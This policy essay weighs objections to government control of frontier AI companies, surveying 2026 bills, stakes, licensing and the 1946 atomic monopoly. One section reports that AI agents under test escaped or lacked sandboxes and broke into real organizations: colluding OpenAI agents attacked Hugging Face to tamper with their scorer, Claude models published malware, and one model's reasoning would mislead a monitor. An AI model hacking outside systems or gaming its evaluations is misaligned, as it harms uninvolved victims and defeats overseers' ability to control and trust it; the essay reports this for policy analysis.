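# The Strongest Objections to Government Control of Advanced AI Companies

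## What government control of an AI company can mean

Government control of an AI company is a state's power to decide, wholly or partly, what the company builds, who may use it and where the money goes. The question concerns only the few frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American and in private hands. During 2026, senators, journalists and even some of the companies' executives argued that this should change or predicted that it would.

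A company trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through clusters of specialized chips. This produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The company then decides how to release the model, which may mean offering a paid service, giving access to a few chosen customers, or publishing the weights. It may eventually make a profit. Nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state with or without compensation, puts the training, the weights, the release decisions and any profit under state control at once. Most of the arrangements that people loosely call nationalization leave some of these with the company.

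### Seven forms of control

| Form of control | Who decides what the company trains | Who decides what it releases | Who takes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | The company | The company, once it has met the duty | Private shareholders |
| Licensing | The company, unless the license also covers training | A regulator | Private shareholders |
| Public stake | The company; the state has a say only if its shares carry votes | The company, with the same exception | All shareholders, the state included |
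| Golden share | The company, within the limits of a government veto | The company, within the limits of a government veto | Private shareholders |
| Compelled production | The government for the work it orders, the company for the rest | The government for the work it orders, the company for the rest | Private shareholders; the government pays for its orders |
| State-led project | The government's project leaders | The government | Whoever the contracts name |
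| Full ownership | The state, or managers it appoints | The state, or managers it appoints | The treasury |

Reporting and testing requirements give the state information and little else. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some production for national defense and require companies to prioritize certain orders. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His June 2026 order is milder and creates a voluntary 30-day process for companies to show the government a model before release.

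The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go further. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. But the bill would not block the release of a model that did badly in testing.

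Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a severe form of licensing in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, so it would restrict training as well as release. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* quotes from the bill.

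Other drafts stop short of that. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on audits, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that it would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

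A public stake is a holding of shares in a private company by a government or public fund, which gives the holder a share of the company's financial gains. The US government acquired one in the chipmaker Intel by converting an $8.9 billion grant into shares, according to Bug's *Država kao dioničar*, a Croatian article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes the mildest designs, which use non-voting shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) and send the returns to a separate fund. A state that holds only these earns money when the company does well but cannot stop it from releasing anything.

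A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto certain company decisions, even if the share pays no dividends. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. In an AI company, the government might be able to veto a sale to a foreign buyer or the publication of model weights. Veto power can let a government block a release, but not order the company to train a model.

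The government can, at least in principle, compel production without taking ownership. An order under the Defense Production Act can require a company to fill the government's orders first. The Cairo Review expects officials to consider such measures if a leading company refuses certain uses, as Anthropic refused some military ones in early 2026. The government's power under the act to put its orders first is clearer than its power to demand a product that does not exist yet, such as a model with different safeguards.

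In a state-led project, a government runs or directs a single program that brings together the country's most advanced AI development. The companies may survive as contractors, and who gets the profit then depends on what they negotiate. Under full state ownership, the profit belongs to the government. France returned the electricity company EDF to full state ownership in 2023 by buying up shares and bonds for 8.56 billion euros, according to Bug's figures.

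The order from weak to strong is only rough, because owning a company is different from controlling it. A government that holds half the shares but has no votes has less say over the next model than a licensing office that owns nothing. Several objections to "nationalization" apply only to ownership or only to control.

### Soft nationalization

A state can also gain control gradually. In soft nationalization, it acquires decisive influence over a company that stays privately owned, through contracts, orders, reviews or small stakes. The researchers who introduced the term into the AI debate in 2024 were forecasting this, not recommending it. They listed thirteen groups of policy levers, including oversight of management, limits on customers, security rules for staff, control of computing power, shareholdings and special taxes. They expected Washington to combine these as its security worries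 grew, matching its response to what each situation seemed to require. It might do rather little if rival states lured away American researchers with huge salaries, but it would impose stronger measures if there were evidence of a Chinese military breakthrough.

They argued against an outright takeover because the industry had absorbed more than $1 trillion of private money, the AI laboratories of Google and Meta were tightly integrated with the rest of those businesses, and American policymakers had spent four decades moving toward private provision. All of this is true, but it may matter less in an emergency. A government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would probably overcome many of these obstacles. In September 2008 the US government took control of the insurer AIG within days. But AIG was collapsing and had little choice, while a healthy AI company with good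 lawyers could put up more resistance.

A 2026 Cairo Review article describes government control as a sequence of stages. The first is visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has access to training runs, limits the release of model weights and has a say over dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. The third is operational integration, in which companies run classified development streams, depend on defense contracts and receive priority access to chips and power. The article expects "hard" nationalization to become a serious option only if these measures disappoint or a crisis intervenes.

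It names four things that could speed the process up:

- a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, especially if its own developer admits that general release is unsafe
- a training run or capability jump that officials discover too late
- military dependence on the models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

On this account, the United States has entered the first stage and is moving along the path, but formal nationalization remains distant. The article's best evidence is the government's temporary restriction of access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026. Nobody could say beforehand which official had the authority to decide on such a release, and companies and agencies seem to have improvised. The scheme is a little too broad, however. Almost any government action, from a questionnaire to a contract, can count as a step along the path, so it is hard to say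 what would count against the forecast. The word "decisive" in the definition helps narrow it. A company that must report its test results but may ignore the government's opinion of them is under regulation, while "soft nationalization" fairly describes the situation of a company that can no longer refuse.

### Who has asked for control, and why

People call for government control for several reasons, and those who share a reason often want different policies. On safety grounds, Sanders and Casar want licensing and a ban. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the companies. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for regulation and outside scrutiny in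 September 2026 but did not propose public ownership.

People who cite national security have predicted government control more often than they have called for it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast a government-run AI project. In March 2026 Alex Karp, who heads the defense software company Palantir, warned that firms that threaten white-collar jobs and spurn the military risk being nationalized. Il Foglio reports that by September he was saying OpenAI and Anthropic wanted government involvement to shift their legal liabilities and steady their finances. Palantir sells to the same government, so neither remark is disinterested.

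Others want the public to share in the wealth. Sanders would put half the ownership of the leading companies in a public fund, and Kalash defends a small passive stake while warning that companies might use it to win lenient treatment from politicians. In Italy the Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to free public institutions from Big Tech's influence. Il Foglio objects, reasonably, that private Italian or European suppliers could also provide that independence.

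The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is less clear. In March 2026, according to Futurism, he said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Altman said he had long favored the idea of a government project, but that one did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. This was a tentative preference, far from an offer to hand over OpenAI. By June, according to Bug, he had suggested to the White House a public fund that would invest in AI companies and pay citizens from the gains, which would require OpenAI to give up far less than a government takeover would.

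Adam Thierer opposes all of this. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution brings demands for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs or wealth-sharing. He may well be right about the history, but it doesn't settle whether AI resembles the earlier technologies.

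Two Senate texts explicitly mention nationalization, but neither would nationalize anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department's testing program to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. The department would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation on federal oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

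Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the same program into a much larger discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. The Cairo Review quotes the nationalization phrase from her draft. The draft also repeats, word for word, the earlier bill's requirements for the recommendation to Congress and its seven-year limit. Her office's public summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the testing program but doesn't mention nationalization. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the idea of even studying it. The Cairo Review treats the phrase as a sign of contingency planning, which seems about right, since the clause asks officials for options without committing Congress to any of them.

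### The political position in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press count in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. In January they will take control of committees, hearings and subpoenas, and House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detection, as the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes.

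Passing laws will be harder. According to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats also disagree with one another about licensing, liability and a bank-style federal charter for AI firms. In early December the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law would contain. The leading proposals were safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch" for some companies. All are among the weaker forms of government control, and none involves public ownership. For now the companies have only a voluntary accord, which their chief executives signed with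 Trump in September.

A public stake in AI companies may be easier to achieve politically than a licensing system. Trump has resisted binding safety rules, but in June he showed interest in government shareholdings in the leading AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked his party for this shift. The Intel deal suggests that an administration can sometimes obtain shares by bargaining, without the new act of Congress that a licensing system would almost certainly need.

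An objection to any of these plans can raise one of three questions. The first is whether control would make models safer and weights harder to steal without too much delay or waste. The second is whether a government could obtain control, given the courts, the Constitution and the sums it might owe shareholders. The third is who would hold that control, and it concerns capture, the use of a public power for the private, partisan or institutional ends of those who hold it or lobby its holders. The same plan can do well on one question and badly on another. A golden share might be cheap to acquire but useless against theft. A licensing office might make models safer under one president, but the next could use it to reward friends.

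## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the safety case for public control

The safety case for public control relies heavily on a series of break-ins that AI models carried out in 2026 while their developers were testing them. The models were working as agents, so they could run programs and pursue a task for hours without a person approving each step. Before releasing a model, a company gives it hacking exercises to find out how dangerous it might be. For these tests, the company usually turns off the safeguards built into the customer version and uses a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no connection to the outside world, to contain the model. In several tests the sandbox failed or had never been sealed, and the agents broke into the systems of real organizations.

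### How the break-ins came to light

The largest attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the company for several days. OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an improvised message board to help one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded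 four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The agents joined the attack to improve their test score. Some of the exercises may have had no solution, and the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving them. The motive that investigators found most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

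OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In early July a security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board. The people leading the repair did not know what the board was for. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

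*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the rest of the timeline. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on July 20 and disclosed this publicly on July 21.

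This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations. The models did not need to escape their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the tests had left them connected to the internet, although they had been told they were not. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic was able to contact had noticed the break-in.

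Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and says it found nothing else of similar severity. Meta has also acknowledged a break-in. One of its models hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

| Break-in | Earliest known activity | Developer traces it to its own model | Public disclosure |
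|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | First signs in May, main attack from July 8 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Claude models at three organizations | April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 |

In these cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what its models had done, but disclosure was still the company's choice. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, mentions that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters reported it.

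The known damage was modest, but OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

### The argument for taking the decision away from the companies

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. A company that tests carelessly can release its model sooner, while outsiders bear some of the risk. In most industries, the law deals with this by making the company pay for the harm afterwards. An October essay in Common Dreams argues that this approach fails for frontier AI. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm, which nobody can do for an existential catastrophe. The essay cites Anthropic's draft share prospectus, seen by Reuters, in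 which the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies are about equally advanced and both think a six-month pause would be wise. If both pause, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other will probably take its customers, some of its best researchers and its next round of investment. Each has a reason to carry on whatever the other does, so both carry on, though both would have preferred to stop. This is a standard collective-action problem, and some executives describe their own position in much the same way. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Amodei said something similar about other countries in February. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*,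 from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. An executive gives up nothing by making such a statement as long as the condition looks unlikely to be met.

Anthropic's finances are better evidence. Common Dreams reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. The part it cannot cancel averages roughly $41 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe even if it stopped training new models. In October it was preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares to the public. Shareholders who buy at a valuation near $2 trillion expect growth and are unlikely to vote for a long pause.

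A company can also withdraw its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made safety its selling point, but it adopted the competitive argument as policy. The accord that six chief executives signed with Trump at the White House on September 29 has the same weakness. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

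If outsiders bear the harm, competition punishes caution and promises don't bind, then someone who does not profit from speed should decide how fast to develop AI. Sen. Bernie Sanders makes a political version of this argument in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, objecting to billionaires deciding the future of AI behind closed doors to maximize their power and profit. The argument for full ownership goes further, since an owner can change a company's purpose and not just forbid some of its actions, as a regulator can. A state that owned all the leading American companies could end the race between them and give up a year of revenue while the researchers caught up.

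The premises are largely sound, but the conclusion also depends on a public owner being in less of a hurry, which freedom from the profit motive does not guarantee. A government may want the next model quickly for its armed forces or because it fears China.

### What public ownership would have changed

Many of the immediate causes were ordinary mistakes. Someone left a connection open, the staff on call misjudged an alert, and monitoring did not cover the tests that needed it most. A public laboratory could make the same mistakes, and one government body had a similar incident that summer. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access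 by design. The institute had no product to sell, but it was testing a model that a private company had trained. The case is therefore evidence about how a public body contains a model, not about how a public owner would have trained it.

Commercial haste is easier to see in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, as of security. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting loopholes.

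Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. Competitors are a plausible cause of the rush, though Anthropic does not blame them. An owner with no release date to meet might have ordered the freeze earlier.

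But researchers don't fully understand why models misbehave, and government ownership would not change that. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. So Anthropic has identified one cause of such behavior, but it can't yet explain the others.

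Mythos 5, for example, kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic looked for a root cause in the training and found no definitive one. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It at first described the July incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but took that back in September after closer study. In a replica of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is progress, but no company or government should be content with 30 percent, and Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science".

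A government that nationalized Anthropic would inherit the same models, researchers and unanswered questions. It could give the researchers more time and make the companies pool their findings, both of which might help a good deal. But it would still not control developers elsewhere. OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable hacking ability soon, including open ones that anyone can download.

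### What the companies' own pauses achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without any law requiring it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

During the pause, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. The new system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, a significant expense for a company in a race with competitors.

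Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and suspended some training for several weeks. Anthropic says the suspension covered only its higher-risk training environments, so Nolan's (2026) description of it as a pause in the training of unreleased models is slightly too broad. The company told Axios that the aim was to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of an effort that began in April, before it knew about any of the break-ins.

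Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the break-ins when the company tested them on it. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake.

These were real sacrifices, and they make it hard to accept the claim from Sanders' office, in early September, that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their talk of pausing. They also count against the strictest version of the competitive argument, that competition never allows a company to slow down alone. But the pauses lasted only weeks, under intense public scrutiny, and nobody knows whether either company would stop for a year while a rival kept going. Each company also chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to restart and assessed its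 own work. Anthropic itself says that pacing across the whole field needs coordination between government and industry.

### Regulation as an alternative to ownership

The main objection to nationalizing AI companies on safety grounds is that the state can legally require them to do nearly everything a careful public owner would do, without buying or seizing them. The 2026 cases allow a rough check of each alternative.

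To be worthwhile, a license for AI companies would have to cover training and testing as well as deployment. A Common Dreams essay proposes that frontier AI companies should need a federal license before they can sell shares to the public. The license would require independent evaluation before deployment and insurance scaled to plausible harms, and it would give officials a power to pause training that no computing contract could override. The essay's best precedent is nuclear power, which Congress opened to private industry in 1954 only under federal license. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype never intended for release, so a license that applied only at deployment would not have covered it.

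Audits already exist in a weak form. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI defined the period they examined and could redact their report, though they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment, but SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

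Anthropic's later agreement with METR is more generous, since it runs for eight weeks at first and lets employees share confidential information. Still, either company could have refused, and a mandatory audit would remove that choice. Embedded evaluators, outside experts based permanently inside the company, would go further because they would be there before anything went wrong, and one of them might have asked about the message board in May.

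Liability works well for the kind of harm that occurred in 2026, where the damage was limited and the victims are identifiable. The Alabama attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, and the organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. So liability depends on a duty to report. The 48-hour deadline that House Democrats have asked for would have changed little at OpenAI, because the deadline runs from detection and OpenAI went public a day after it traced the attack to its own agents. A reporting rule also needs a monitoring standard, because otherwise companies that monitor their systems poorly will have fewer break-ins to report.

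The Sanders–Casar bill is by far the toughest of these alternatives. Its new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including development. According to the press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. US policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building one. The Los Angeles Times reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. The companies' ownership would not change, but the department's power to order a company to destroy its best product would give it more control than most owners ever use.

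The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence, which matters because the penalty is 20 years in prison. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already meet this test, and a defense lawyer could argue just as confidently that they don't.

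TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes the related point that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. It also warns that a ban in one country might help developers in others, but that objection applies equally to a nationalized company that slows down.

### Whether a regulator could keep up

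Supporters of public ownership can reply that a regulator will always know less than an owner and act later. A regulator depends largely on what the company shows it, whereas an owner can appoint the managers, read every log and cancel a training run before it begins. The regulator's disadvantage may also be growing. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

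But OpenAI owned everything involved, and the people who handled the July repair still didn't know that one of its teams had seen the message board in May. A government department that owned OpenAI would have been further from that team than OpenAI's own executives were. Public ownership wouldn't help much with speed either. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to judge a serious alert, which is too little time for a regulator or a cabinet secretary. Under any owner, the people on site have to make that decision, and outsiders can only set the rules beforehand and check that staff follow them.

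An owner has more control over slower decisions, such as how many engineers should work on security or whether to start the next big training run, because an owner can give orders while a regulator mostly grants or refuses permission. But a regulator can make a license conditional on staffing and monitoring, and can station inspectors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at commercial reactors. The government would need to hire people who can judge the evidence, which is a serious difficulty. That difficulty doesn't favor ownership, though, because a government that can't staff a licensing office couldn't run the laboratory either.

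Public ownership still has one clear advantage over regulation if training has to stop for a long time. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to stop training for a year, the company would still owe its computing suppliers tens of billions of dollars. It would have strong reason to fight the order in court, and the regulator would have to worry about bankrupting it. A state owner could cover the loss out of taxes. Anyone who expects a halt of a year or more to be necessary therefore has a safety argument for public ownership, or at least for public money to cover the company's losses. But for failures like those of 2026, a regulator with power over training and testing would provide most of the protection that public ownership would.

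### Where the measures stand in December 2026

The United States has no such regulator yet. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members cited the escapes of AI agents when urging their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov. Three months later, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still disagreed on whether federal rules should override the growing number of state laws and had not decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI.

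In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing bills to slow it down.

The Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds in the outgoing Republican Congress. Sanders plans to revive it when the new one convenes in January.

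## The American atomic monopoly, 1946 to 1954

Between 1946 and 1954 the US government owned almost everything needed to release atomic energy, including plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants that made them. People who want to nationalize AI companies cite this monopoly as a case of a democracy taking a dangerous technology into public ownership. Their opponents reply that the government put bombs first and that its monopoly held back nuclear power.

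### The case for repeating it

Ackerman, who calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, bases his argument on distrust of the people who own it. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports because, as he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, since California's 2025 AI safety law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. But his main argument doesn't depend on the bill. Some of the companies' own researchers say that AI may kill everyone, and one at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Ackerman writes that the companies are either building an extinction machine or exaggerating to inflate their value, and that the public can't tell which. That is a good reason for outside scrutiny, though inspectors and securities regulators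 could find out which is true without the government owning the companies.

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company that worked with Caltech, made a more detailed proposal in Politico in 2023, which Portside reprinted as *There’s Only One Way To Control AI*. His company had trained a system to match photographs of faces. One night it linked a colleague's son to his father, though nobody had taught it to look for family resemblance, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm couldn't explain how it had made the match. Jennings concluded that transparency rules would achieve little and that Congress could never update its safeguards fast enough. He also thought a pause would mainly help China, and leaving AI to the market would be "like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse".

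Jennings therefore wanted the next president to take control of the most advanced models and put them under a "Humane AI Commission", run by experts and as apolitical as possible. He based the idea on the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946. Tanglao (2024), in *p0925 to whom does the world belong*, quotes a Boston Review essay by Alexander Hartley that explains the appeal of that arrangement, in which the government owned the nuclear weapons program but left most of the work to contractors. A commission would still face the problem that Jennings's engineer could not solve.

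By June 2026 Jennings, the best-known advocate of the atomic model, favored licensing, a weaker form of government control. He told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that companies should keep owning and building their models but should need approval from a panel of experts before releasing the most powerful ones, as drug makers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. In 2023 he had criticized that kind of system because it would burden small companies.

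Others have kept part of the idea. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning failed AI companies into national laboratories. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, writes that AGI might change the security environment as much as the atomic bomb did.

### What the Manhattan Project achieved

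Much of the precedent's appeal comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and tested a bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, most of them building or running factories. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic's non-cancelable computing commitments average more than that per year.

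More than 80 percent of the money went to two sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 percent. Nobody knew at first which method of enriching uranium would work, so the Army paid for several at once. A private company would have found this hard to justify, but the government cared more about time than money.

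The government owned the plants, but private contractors built and ran most of them. DuPont built Hanford, Union Carbide ran one of the Oak Ridge plants, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The project is therefore good evidence that a state can direct private engineers toward an urgent goal, but much weaker evidence about whether civil servants could do the engineers' work.

The American atomic monopoly is also a poor example of restraint. The original reason for the bomb was the fear that Germany would build one first, and that reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Los Alamos had no shareholders to satisfy, but its leaders then sped up their work, as Klare (2025) points out in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*.

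### What Congress made public in 1946

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, essentially plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission could lend small amounts to researchers and hospitals, though never enough for a bomb, and it had to recall the material from anyone who broke its safety rules. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to sell or move the ore.

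The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that produced fissionable material, apart from research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. Because uranium reactors produce plutonium, which is fissionable, this rule barred private companies from owning full-size power reactors. Companies could not get a license to run one either, because Congress had forbidden licenses for any commercial activity that produced fissionable material. Before licensing any other commercial use, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social and economic effects and then wait 90 days.

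The Act controlled information similarly. It classed everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power as "restricted data", unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. This included discoveries by private scientists. Anyone who needed access first had to pass an FBI investigation, and anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also stopped the government from sharing industrial know-how with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

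Congress barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it revoked existing ones in return for compensation. Owners of some other atomic patents had to license them but could apply for a reasonable royalty.

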